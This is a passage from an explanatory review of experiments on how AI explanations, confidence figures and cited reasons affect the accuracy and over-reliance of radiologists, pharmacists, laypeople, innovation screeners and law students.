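Even so, a list might mislead in ways that a line of reasoning does not. Spitzer and colleagues point to research on fault trees, diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a failure. People who see several named causes tend to think the diagram is complete and give too little thought to missing causes. A radiologist shown five diagnoses may likewise choose among the five, but GPT-4's list left out the correct diagnosis in four of the 20 cases. A single diagnosis doesn't look like a complete list, so a radiologist who finds something wrong with it has to think of alternatives.

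The researchers' example suggests a further reason. When an explanation goes through the findings one at a time, the reader can see which of them the answer accounts for, whereas a list organized by diagnosis can omit an awkward finding from every entry. In the example, a woman had a painful mass around an eye that had been blind for years, and scans showed growths in her liver and spine. The correct diagnosis was a melanoma that had started in the eye. The list of five diagnoses put metastatic carcinoma first, citing the growths in the liver and spine, and did not include melanoma or mention the blindness. The step-by-step version considered each finding in turn and reached melanoma from the long-standing blindness.

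But the same step-by-step text listed the surgical removal of the eye under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", although it gave no laboratory result. The diagnosis was right, but a radiologist who had time to read only the headings could think that a laboratory had already confirmed it.

It is less clear how often the list changed anyone's mind. The radiologists gave only one answer, so those who agreed with a wrong first item might have reached the same diagnosis without the list. Metastatic carcinoma, for example, is an obvious diagnosis to consider in a patient with growths in several organs. The groups were also small, so some of the difference between them could reflect differences in the radiologists' skill.

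### The time it takes to read reasons

Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit, but they required at least ten seconds per case and recorded how long radiologists took. After they adjusted for decision time and for the length of the AI's text and of the radiologists' answers, the gain from step-by-step reasoning fell from 12.2 points to 4.6. Length is part of what distinguishes the formats, so the adjustment may have removed some of the benefit of the reasons themselves. It is still unclear how much of the gain would remain if radiologists had to make up the reading time elsewhere.

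At the reading speed that the contract researchers assumed, 189 words take about 41 seconds to read and the 63-word short answer takes 14. Whether the difference matters depends on how much other work the text saves the reader. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a test that measured how long radiologists took to report when they saw either the AI's labels alone or its full reasoning with a structured report. The radiologists said that after a bare label, such as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), they still had to go back to the image to find and describe the problem. Reasons that give the finding's location can shorten that search.

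The same readers felt more confident when the AI agreed with them, most of all when it gave its full reasoning. These survey ratings don't measure accuracy. If readers gain this confidence even when they and the AI are both wrong, the AI's reasons could make their shared mistakes even harder to notice.

### Mammogram readers and prompts without reasons

Some experts spend less than 41 seconds on a whole case. A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 followed the eye movements of ten people reading mammograms. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment, with readers who worked for Britain's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool marked suspicious areas and gave each a score out of 100, displaying only those that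 scored at least 10. It gave no reasons, so the experiment tested only the effect of its marks and scores.

The test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median sensitivity on these, the share of cancers that a reader caught, fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, or from about ten cancers to five or six. The typical reader therefore held on to at most a little more than half of their right answers. Readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods.

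On 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity, the share of normal cases they correctly left alone, rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. In one normal case, the AI displayed three prompts with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. Or readers may have become less willing to call patients back whatever the AI displayed, which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms. All the readers did the sessions in the same order, so the AI's effect also can't be separated from the effect of anything else that changed over the six weeks.

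The researchers recorded reading time, but there is no mention of a time limit in the account. The median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Some of the extra nine seconds may be due to the images, since a breast with many suspicious areas would take longer to read even without prompts.

Written reasons would have been hard to supply where they were most needed, because when the tool missed a cancer, it displayed no mark to explain. The contract reviewers had the same difficulty with answers of "not mentioned". A rationale can give an expert grounds to question a reported finding, but the radiologist has to search for a missed one without help, and in this experiment radiologists did that search less well.

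An experiment on mammograms by Pesapane and colleagues, in *European Radiology*, did add a kind of explanation, in the form of heat maps that colour the areas that most influenced the AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations alone, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and heat maps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. AuntMinnieEurope reports that when radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed 36% of the altered ratings without heat maps and 18% with them. When they saw it second, they followed 34% and 17%, so the order made little difference.

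With heat maps, radiologists followed wrong advice half as often, the best result for any explanation in these radiology studies, but the way the researchers created the errors may account for it. They altered the AI's rating, while the heat map presumably still reflected the original analysis, so a radiologist could notice the mismatch. When an AI misreads an image on its own, the rating and the heat map both come from that misreading and are likely to agree. Every reader also saw the heat maps last, after two earlier passes through the same examinations.

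## Confidence figures with and without explanations: pharmacists and other studies

In the first half of 2023, Lester, Rowell and colleagues chose at random which of 30 licensed American pharmacists would see a confidence figure, and timed every decision (*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, 2025). None of the radiology experiments randomized who saw a confidence figure, so they cannot show what one does by itself.

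### Pharmacists checking filled medicines

Before a bottle of pills leaves a pharmacy, a pharmacist checks that it contains the right drug. In the trial, pharmacists did this on a screen by comparing a photo of a filled bottle with a reference photo of the correct pill, then accepting or rejecting the fill. Each pharmacist checked 100 fills alone and 100 with an AI, in random order. For 15 pharmacists the AI gave only a verdict, and for the other 15 it also showed its uncertainty.

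The AI was an image-recognition network that identified the pill in each photo. The plain display gave a yes or no for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other display added a bar chart of probabilities. The researchers calculated these by having the network make 50 predictions for each photo, with random parts of the network switched off each time, much like asking a language model the same question repeatedly. The yes-or-no marks are a very simple rationale, so the trial tested the effect of adding uncertainty to brief reasons, whereas most studies test the effect of adding reasons to a verdict.

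The network normally identifies 98% of pills correctly. The researchers selected harder cases, so that its advice was right on 82 of the 100 fills.

| | Cases | Right alone | Right with plain verdict | Right with uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fill, AI accepts | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct fill, AI rejects | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong fill, AI rejects | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
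| Wrong fill, AI accepts | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All cases | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

(Pharmacists working alone judged a different set of photos, without advice, so their figures are averages over all correct fills and all wrong fills.)

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's uncertainty protects against bad advice to accept a wrong fill. Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty made the right decision in 83.3% of these cases, against 76.7% for those who saw the plain verdict. But there were only two such cases and 15 pharmacists in each group, so the difference is 25 right decisions out of 30 against 23. The 22 wrong fills that the AI rightly rejected provide better evidence. Pharmacists who saw the plain verdict accepted a wrong fill in about 27 of 330 decisions, compared with about 13 of 330 for those who saw the uncertainty.

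### What the doubt cost

The drawback of showing the AI's uncertainty was that pharmacists rejected more of the correct fills it had accepted. Those who saw the plain verdict rejected only about 7 of these in 900 decisions, while those who saw the uncertainty rejected about 53. Pharmacists working alone rejected correct fills about as often as those who saw the uncertainty, so the bar chart mostly removed the reassurance that a plain approval gave.

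Lester and colleagues think the chart reminded pharmacists that the AI could be wrong. Pharmacists can be legally responsible for dispensing a wrong medicine and tend to dislike ambiguity, so when in doubt they reject the fill. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis would more likely go back to their own. But caution can't fully explain the results, because when the AI wrongly rejected a correct fill, pharmacists who saw the uncertainty chart accepted the fill more often than those who didn't. The chart may have shown them which rejections to doubt, although the difference is only about 12 decisions in 240.

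Over the whole trial, the group with the plain verdict let about 34 wrong fills through and rejected 52 correct ones. The group that saw the uncertainty let 18 wrong fills through and rejected 86 correct ones, which is about two more unnecessary rejections for each extra wrong fill caught. Lester and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile, since a wrong medicine can put a patient in hospital.

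In a real pharmacy, showing the AI's uncertainty would cause more unnecessary rejections for each error caught than it did in the trial, because far fewer than 24% of fills are wrong. Suppose 2% were wrong and the AI's advice was nearly always right. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial, then for every thousand fills, those shown the uncertainty would catch about one more wrong fill and make about 50 more unnecessary rejections. An average American community pharmacy fills some 1,200 prescriptions a week, so it would have about 60 extra rejections weekly. Pharmacists who kept finding their doubts unfounded would probably stop acting on them.

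Pharmacists over-relied on the plain verdict mainly when the AI wrongly rejected a correct fill. In those cases, only 81% of decisions were right, compared with 95% for pharmacists working alone. If all errors count equally, the plain verdict still did better overall because the AI was usually right. By the same arithmetic as in the second section, showing the uncertainty would produce more right decisions only if the AI's advice were right in less than about two-thirds of cases.

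### Faster with more to look at

Pharmacists typically took five to nine seconds per case. Those who saw the AI's uncertainty were 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster than those who saw only its verdict, in all four kinds of case. They were also faster than pharmacists working alone, except when the AI wrongly rejected a correct fill. In those cases, any pharmacist who could see that the fill was correct would disagree with the AI. Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty took 7.6 seconds on these cases, compared with 9.3 for those who saw only the verdict.

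The people who saw the chart decided sooner, which is odd because they had more to look at. The chart may not be the reason, since the two groups contained different people. Those with the plain verdict were on average seven years older (43 against 36), and five of them had worked for more than 20 years, compared with one in the other group. The researchers mention no time limit, and they did not have participants' first answers, so they could not calculate how often people were right to change their answers or keep them.

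Lester and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Wysocki and colleagues in which explanations sped up health professionals' decisions when they agreed with the AI, but made no significant difference to decision time when they disagreed.

### Physicians shown two kinds of explanation

In a 2022 experiment that varied the explanation instead, physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice, and the AI's confidence differed from case to case. Some saw local explanations, which point to features of the patient's own image, and others saw global ones, which compare the image with typical examples. RSNA reports that when the advice was right, physicians got 92.8% of diagnoses right with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, they got 23.6% and 26.1% right, respectively.

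Physicians who saw local explanations were 7.5 points more accurate when the advice was right and 2.5 points less accurate when it was wrong than those who saw the other kind. They also spent less time considering the advice, and Paul Yi, one of the researchers, said they tended to trust it more quickly whether or not it was right. That saves time under a deadline, but an expert about to accept a wrong diagnosis needs a reason to slow down. The comparison doesn't show how either kind of explanation compares with none.

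### Laypeople shown misleading confidence labels

The other experiments on confidence figures mostly tested laypeople, whose results may not carry over to professionals. The pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty went against its advice in about 300 decisions and were right in almost four-fifths of them. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, described in the second section, laypeople who went against the AI were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Explanations may also affect the two groups differently. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* points to an August 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* by Xu and colleagues, who report that explanations had divergent effects on clinicians and laypeople diagnosing skin conditions.

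Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when confidence labels mislead in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI conference, 2026). They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had got about a quarter right. The AI gave no reasons, and the researchers mention no time limit.

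The AI's confidence label was appropriate on eight puzzles, meaning it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. The label was misleading on seven puzzles and medium on five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the AI's advice when the label was appropriate, and by 2 points when it was misleading.

| AI's confidence label | Switched to a right answer (correct switching rate) | Kept a right answer against wrong advice (correct holding rate) |
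|---|---|---|
| High | about 65% | about 68% |
| Medium | about 41% | about 93% |
| Low | about 14% | about 88% |

(These rates are approximate, since they follow from odds that Fregosi and colleagues report.)

When the AI was wrong, participants gave up about a third of their right answers if its confidence label was high, compared with 12% if the label was low. Underconfident labels did even more damage, because participants switched to the AI's right answer only 14% of the time, ignoring about six out of seven chances to correct a mistake. They switched about as rarely when a low-confidence answer was right as when it was wrong, so they may have stopped examining the answer once they saw the label. With a high-confidence label, they switched about twice as often to right answers as to wrong ones, so they were still using some judgment of their own.

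Participants also rated the advice for usefulness on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice scored 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, but whether the label matched the advice's correctness mattered much less (2.21 when it did, 2.09 when it didn't). User satisfaction would therefore be a poor way to judge whether a system's confidence figures are reliable.

Fregosi and colleagues compared cases in which the label helped with cases in which it misled. This isn't quite a comparison of calibrated and miscalibrated systems, because even a perfectly calibrated AI makes some confident errors. The two sets of cases also used different puzzles, so some of the difference in results may come from the puzzles. The study had no group without labels, so it can't show whether a mixture of good and bad labels is better than none.

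### What explanations added to a confidence figure

Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, studied confidence and reasons together. They recruited 112 laypeople through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked them to guess from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year. Participants answered, saw the prediction of a statistical model that was right on 75% of these cases, and answered again.

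There were four groups, each with more information than the one before:

- The first saw only the prediction.
- The second also saw the model's probability for it.
- The third also saw the model's recall for each income class, meaning the share of people in that class whom it identifies correctly.
- The fourth also saw charts, made with SHAP, of how much each fact had influenced this prediction and the model's predictions in general.

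Nobody saw explanations without confidence figures, so the study shows what reasons add to a figure but not what they do alone.

People who saw only the prediction and its probability ended up more accurate than both the model and their own first answers. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further. When Papantonis and Belle separated the cases by confidence, accuracy rose mainly where people were unsure and the model was confident, which is consistent with the odds formula in the first section. Where both were confident, accuracy fell slightly, and the fall was statistically significant only in the group with explanations.

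The results for changed answers are similar, though the numbers are small. The published percentages are consistent with 39 right answers out of 58 changes in the group shown the probability, and 24 out of 41 in the group shown everything. People with explanations changed their answers less often and, if anything, were right less often when they did.

Explanations did improve people's understanding of the model. In a quiz afterwards, 64% of those who had seen explanations could name the fact that had most influenced a given prediction, while nobody in the other groups could. They were also better at predicting the model's answer for a new person and at saying which changes would reverse it. But they were no better at spotting its errors, which is the skill an expert needs in a disagreement. This group had also had to pass a short test on reading the charts before taking part, so they may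 have been more capable or careful from the start.

Showing the model's recall strongly affected which predictions participants followed. When participants were unsure and the model was confident, those who saw its recall followed 89% of its lower-income predictions and 41% of its higher-income predictions, compared with 60% and 57% without the recall figures. But recall was the wrong figure to show, because someone deciding whether to accept a prediction needs to know the model's precision (how often such predictions are right), which can be high even when recall is low. The contract reviewers had a similar problem, as their instructions gave an F1 score as the AI's "accuracy".

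### An explanation or a probability

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared written explanations with probabilities in *The Persuasion Paradox*, but never showed anyone both. Their participants were not experts in the tasks. The contract section mentioned the first of their three experiments under the paper's later title. In that experiment, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. People who were surest of their own answer adopted the AI's answer 36% of the time, compared with 82% for the least sure.

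The second experiment used visual puzzles with eight possible answers, and the third used logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Each group had 20 people, who saw ten questions. The AI was always right on six and wrong on four.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
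| Visual puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law-school questions: nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law-school questions: AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law-school questions: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law-school questions: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues argued from the visual puzzles that fluent explanations substantially reduce people's ability to recover from an AI's errors. In the revised version, the differences in recovery among the four AI-supported groups narrowly missed significance (p = .055). SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) dates the revision to 18 August 2026 and notes that the word "persuasion" no longer appears in the text. The paper's new title, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making: Different Strategies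 for Different Tasks*, reflects the more modest conclusion.

The first version reported a significant difference in recovery (p < .001), but the test result it gave for recovery was the same as the one for accuracy. The test also seems to have covered six groups, including people who worked without an AI and so had no AI errors to recover from. The revised result is more believable, but it doesn't show that the two displays are equally good, since the groups were small and the gap between 13 recoveries out of 80 and 30 out of 80 is large.

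Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret. The explanations came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for such puzzles. The researchers also chose a separate set of ten puzzles for each group. One model's wrong answers may have been easier to spot. The probability display also covered all eight options, so when the AI's first choice was wrong, people may have found the right answer by looking at its second choice, which is a different benefit from knowing how much to doubt the first.

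The result was reversed on the law-school questions. People who saw the AI's explanations did best both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. These explanations informed people, in the second section's terms. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal question, but have to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. The content may also have mattered, since the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every answer choice, which apparently gave readers material for judging the alternatives.

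The probabilities on the law-school questions were also much less informative than those on the visual puzzles. The researchers had asked the model to state them, and it often gave its answer a very high probability whether it was right or wrong, so the figures were no help, as in the contract study. On the visual puzzles, DCNet's probabilities followed its accuracy more closely, although the researchers had not calibrated them.

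Cohen and colleagues also calculated the effect of accepting the AI's answer whenever its probability was more than 10 points above the next one's, and leaving all other cases to the person. On the visual puzzles, this rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from cases where the AI was right and fairly sure but people had rejected its answer, even though they could see the probabilities.

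### The AI's record on similar cases

A confidence figure comes from the model itself. Another option is to show how often the model was right on similar past cases. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues tested both with 272 laypeople, who judged whether 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI, a statistical model, was right about 32 of the 40. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, which let them see how far to trust the figures.

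To find similar cases, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, on the AI's mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups by their characteristics, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for the person's group, for example "82.5%", beside its overall accuracy of 80%. The tree correctly predicted whether the AI's answer was right only 66% of the time.

People working alone got 78.0% right. Those who saw the AI's verdict got 79.0%, and those who also knew that it was 80% accurate got 79.6%. Those given a confidence figure for each case got 82.5%, and those given the record on similar cases got 81.5%. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, and a test of all five groups fell just short of significance. An overall accuracy figure can't help much in a disagreement, because it is the same for every case and so doesn't show which answers to doubt.

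The researchers chose the eight wrong answers so that the confidence figure and the record were low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. The table shows how each addition changed the odds that people followed the AI, compared with when they saw only its verdict.

| Added to the verdict | AI right | AI wrong, figure low | AI wrong, figure high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | × 1.3 | × 1.4 (not significant) | × 1.3 (not significant) |
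| Confidence figure | × 2.1 | × 0.6 | × 2.8 |
| Record on similar cases | × 2.2 | × 0.6 | × 1.9 |

The confidence figure and the record on similar cases both helped when they correctly indicated whether the AI was right, and did harm when they were misleading. When the AI was wrong but the figures were high, the record seems to have done less harm than the confidence figure, though the difference was not significant.

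In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Wang (2026) and four co-authors advise on AI for doctors using what is evidently the same experiment, in which no doctors took part. They say that seeing the AI's record on similar past cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 figures don't support that, because in those cases people who saw the record were more likely to follow the wrong answer than people who saw no figure at all. The plain confidence figure also led to a slightly higher score than the record did.

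In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), the AI showed clinicians chest X-rays with the same diagnostic label as its suggestion, and the clinicians judged whether these resembled the patient's. Clinicians became more accurate, and radiologists who were unsure of their diagnosis improved most. The retrieved X-rays are evidence about the patient rather than a record of the AI's performance, so a radiologist can use them without deciding how far to trust the AI. However, comparing several X-rays takes longer than reading a percentage.

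## Written reasons without a confidence figure: innovation judges and court reviewers

Reading an AI's reasons takes time, so under a deadline their value may depend on how quickly an expert can check them. Two experiments gave people a time limit and a language model's recommendations with written reasons but no confidence figure, and the results seem to conflict. People screening entries to an innovation contest followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, but they did not choose better entries. Law students reviewing court cases with an AI became faster and more accurate.

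### Innovation judges with two and a half minutes per entry

MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds social ventures, rejects about half of its applicants in a first screening. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2024 study in which 228 people screened 48 entries to MIT Solve's challenge on fair access to health care. Wright (2026) calls them all experienced evaluators in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, but only 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates. Another 113 were business undergraduates, and 43 came from a leadership programme for students and recent graduates.

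An entry had to meet five criteria to pass. Three were factual: it had to have at least a prototype, address the challenge, and use technology. The other two required judging whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

OpenAI's GPT-4 assessed each criterion separately, wrote about 200 words of reasons and gave a percentage chance of passing. To pass, an entry needed at least 75% on every criterion. The researchers call this cut-off somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. Twenty of the 48 entries passed. The researchers say the display included recommendations and reasons, but they don't mention percentages.

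Each participant worked in two of three conditions: without recommendations, with a pass-or-fail recommendation on each criterion, and with recommendations and reasons. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each entry.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement with the AI, all entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
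| Agreement when the AI passed the entry | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when it failed the entry on a factual criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Agreement when it failed the entry on a matter of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The reasons clearly affected agreement only for rejections on matters of judgment, raising it by about 12 points. Going by the percentages, about 17 of GPT-4's 28 rejections were of this kind, so the result depends on a small set of entries. Experts followed these rejections about as readily as non-experts.

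### What the reasons did to the quality of decisions

Successive versions of the research report different effects on decision quality. In the version above, Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with ratings from outside judges. Screeners who saw only the recommendation picked better entries than those who also saw reasons and those who saw neither. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both AI groups did better than people alone, and that reasons added no further improvement. The newest version, which Wright quotes, finds that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons.

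Each version reports that people did no better with a recommendation and reasons than with a recommendation alone. The versions differ on whether people given both did better than people given no recommendation.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the newest version used four human experts as its benchmark. Adding reasons reduced false passes, in which screeners let through an entry the experts would have rejected, but substantially increased rejections of entries the experts thought should advance. Neither Okoone nor Wright gives the error rates, so the size of the trade-off is unclear.

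GPT-4's strictness could explain much of this pattern. It failed 58% of the entries, while people without recommendations failed 32%, so following it more closely would tend to reduce false passes and increase false rejections. According to Okoone, the researchers also point to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Yet people who saw a recommendation to pass an entry without any reasons already agreed with it 88% of the time, which left little room for reasons to increase agreement.

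Screeners took about the same time in all three conditions, so any time they spent on the reasons left less for the entry itself. At the reading speed the contract researchers assumed, one 200-word rationale takes 44 seconds, almost a third of the time allowed. Reading all five would take more than three and a half minutes, which is longer than the limit.

Mouse clicks give a rough measure of effort. Among people who saw reasons, those who clicked more while studying an entry were more likely to overrule the AI when it had rejected the entry on factual grounds. Lane and colleagues found no such link for rejections on matters of judgment, and suggest that people relied on the written reasons in those cases instead of looking further. In the newest version of their paper, they conclude that the reasons suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person rightly rejects the AI's recommendation.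 The click data are only suggestive, though, because people who already doubted a recommendation may have clicked more to find grounds for overruling it.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested written reasons on classification tasks. According to a summary by the news site PulseAugur, the reasons made people rely more on the AI but did not make them significantly more accurate than its predictions alone. More persuasive reasons may also have slowed people down and made them worse at recognising which predictions were right.

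### Law students with ten minutes per case

When someone sued over a debt does not respond, an American court can rule against them by default. Companies that buy unpaid debts bring many of these cases, and court staff must check that the company's papers meet the legal requirements. A case file is about 55 pages long, and staff may have as little as four minutes to review it. Worledge and colleagues audited 100 default judgments that a California court had granted and found four with defects that should have prevented judgment.

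They then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with ten minutes per case, and marked seven requirements as satisfied or not satisfied. Any requirement a student had not reached when time ran out counted as satisfied.

The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and produced its citations in several steps:

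1. Software converted the scanned filings to text and retrieved the four or ten pages most relevant to a requirement.
2. GPT-4.1 picked out the quotations and tables needed to judge the requirement.
3. A program looked for each of these in the original filing. It replaced the model's version with an exact copy and discarded anything it could not find.
4. GPT-4.1 wrote a recommendation and an explanation that cited only the surviving passages.

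A student could click a citation to open the original page, usually with the passage highlighted. This rules out invented quotations, but the model can still choose the wrong passage or draw the wrong conclusion from the right one.

Students with the assistant got about 93% of requirements right, compared with 88% for those without it. They were also faster, taking about 36 seconds per requirement instead of 49.

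| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is too old | 78% | 88% | 86% | 33% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 86% | 91% | 89% | 31% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% | 19% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
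| Sworn declaration | 96% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 90% | 93% | 23% |

Accuracy improved most for the payment date and the written-off balance, with about half as many errors. These were the only two requirements with a statistically significant gain in accuracy. For both, students have to search many pages for one fact, as they do for the address and the sworn declaration. Students saved the most time on these four requirements.

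### Fewer false alarms, but few extra defects

The published figures imply that more than nine-tenths of the improvement with the assistant came from fewer false alarms. Each group made 1,519 judgments, 105 of them about a real defect. Students working alone rejected about 154 satisfied requirements, while students with the assistant rejected about 85. Missed defects fell only from 24 to 18.

That makes sense if students who couldn't find a date or an address in 55 pages concluded that it was missing. A quotation with a link to the page would let them correct this mistake in seconds.

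Students with the assistant caught more defects mainly because they noticed more often that the amount requested did not match the complaint. They caught 18 of these 19 defects, while students working alone caught 11, but they also raised about six more false alarms. On the other six requirements combined, students with the assistant caught 69 of 86 defects and those without it caught 70. The assistant can quote two conflicting amounts, but it has nothing to quote when a document is missing, as with "not mentioned" in the contract study.

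Worledge and colleagues don't separately report what happened when the assistant was wrong. Without the students' first answers, we also can't calculate how often they correctly changed or kept their answers. The error totals give only a partial picture. On the payment date, the assistant alone made about 30 errors and students using it made 25, so they must have corrected about five more errors than they added. On matching amounts, the assistant alone made 16 errors and students using it made 21.

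Across all seven requirements, the assistant alone made about 114 errors and students using it made about 103. This difference is a small sign of complementarity, but the researchers report no test of whether it could be due to chance. A student who accepted every recommendation without opening any citations would have done almost as well.

### Whether ease of checking explains the results

Worledge and colleagues based the assistant's design on a proposal from earlier research that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the AI's answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as doing the task, and people tended to accept the AI's answer. The researcher Helena Vasconcelos argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation if it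 is simpler than the task.

On this account, the assistant's reasons helped because a student could check a quoted payment date much faster than they could find it. No passage in a contest entry can settle whether the entry is good enough, so a screener can check the reasons for that judgment only by judging the entry themselves. The innovation results fit this account in part, since reasons increased agreement only on criteria where there was little to check. If the account is right, reasons on factual criteria should make people agree more with right recommendations and less with wrong ones. These effects could offset each other and leave average agreement unchanged, as it was, but the published figures do not show whether people became more selective.

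The AI's accuracy could explain much of the difference, even if people did no checking. The court assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so students would usually gain by following it. Suppose reasons raise agreement by 5 percentage points, whether the AI is right or wrong. If the AI is right 93% of the time, the reasons add 4.3 right answers per hundred, almost as much as the gain in the court trial. If it is right only 40% of the time, the same reasons lead to one fewer right answer per hundred.

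The requirements that gained most in the court trial fit both explanations. They involved the most searching, but they were also the ones on which the assistant had its largest lead over unaided students. The time savings fit both explanations too, because accepting a recommendation without checking it is also faster than searching.

It is also unclear how often GPT-4 was right to reject contest entries. People who saw no recommendations disagreed with three-quarters of the rejections that involved matters of judgment, which suggests that many were wrong. But those people were more lenient than the organisers wanted.

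The two experiments also made different comparisons. Worledge and colleagues compared students who had recommendations, explanations and citations with students who had none of these, so we can't tell from their experiment what the citations added. The innovation experiment compared recommendations with reasons to recommendations without them. If the court experiment had included a group that saw only recommendations, that group might have matched the students who saw citations, and then the two results would not conflict.

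Uncertainty about the right answers is a less likely explanation. In the court trial, the majority view of three law students counted as correct, and they agreed only moderately on the two requirements that gained most. In the innovation experiment, the benchmark was expert opinion about early-stage ventures. Random errors in such benchmarks can hide a small benefit of giving reasons, but they would not normally produce a substantial rise in false rejections.

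Inexperience does not explain much either. The law students were new to court review and still improved, and the reasons for rejecting an entry swayed MIT Solve's experts about as much as they swayed the undergraduates. In that experiment, however, an "expert" was someone connected with MIT Solve, whether or not they had a record of picking good ventures.

Time pressure may matter more, because it was much greater for the innovation judges. The unaided law students needed only about five minutes and 40 seconds of their ten minutes. At the same pace, a four-minute limit would let them finish about five of the seven requirements, while students with the assistant would finish nearly all seven. Worledge and colleagues think a shorter limit could therefore increase the assistant's benefit. But it would leave less time to open the cited pages, and students who stopped checking would adopt more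 of the assistant's errors.

Ease of checking remains a plausible explanation, especially for the drop in false alarms, but neither experiment isolates it. A direct test would keep the cases and recommendations the same and randomly vary whether people see no reasons, reasons without citations, or reasons with linked quotations. It would mainly measure whether people who can open the source reject more of the wrong recommendations.

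### Reasons with the answer withheld

If reasons mainly persuade people to accept an answer, a system could show the reasons and hide the answer. Fact-checkers did best with a similar approach, which gave them quoted evidence without a verdict. *ReasonScaffold* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026) tried hiding the answer when showing people a language model's reasoning about the tone of remarks from conversations. Four experienced annotators labelled 500 remarks as positive, negative or neutral, and also judged whether they expressed an opinion. They then read the model's step-by-step analysis of each remark, without its label or a confidence figure, and could revise their own labels. The paper mentions no time limit.

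The study measured agreement between annotators, not accuracy. Agreement rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for tone and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinions, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators changed only about 1% of their labels. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava take this as a sign that the reasoning clarified a few ambiguous remarks without overriding anyone's judgment. They also warn that the reasoning may have given the annotators a shared bias, which would raise agreement without making their labels more accurate.

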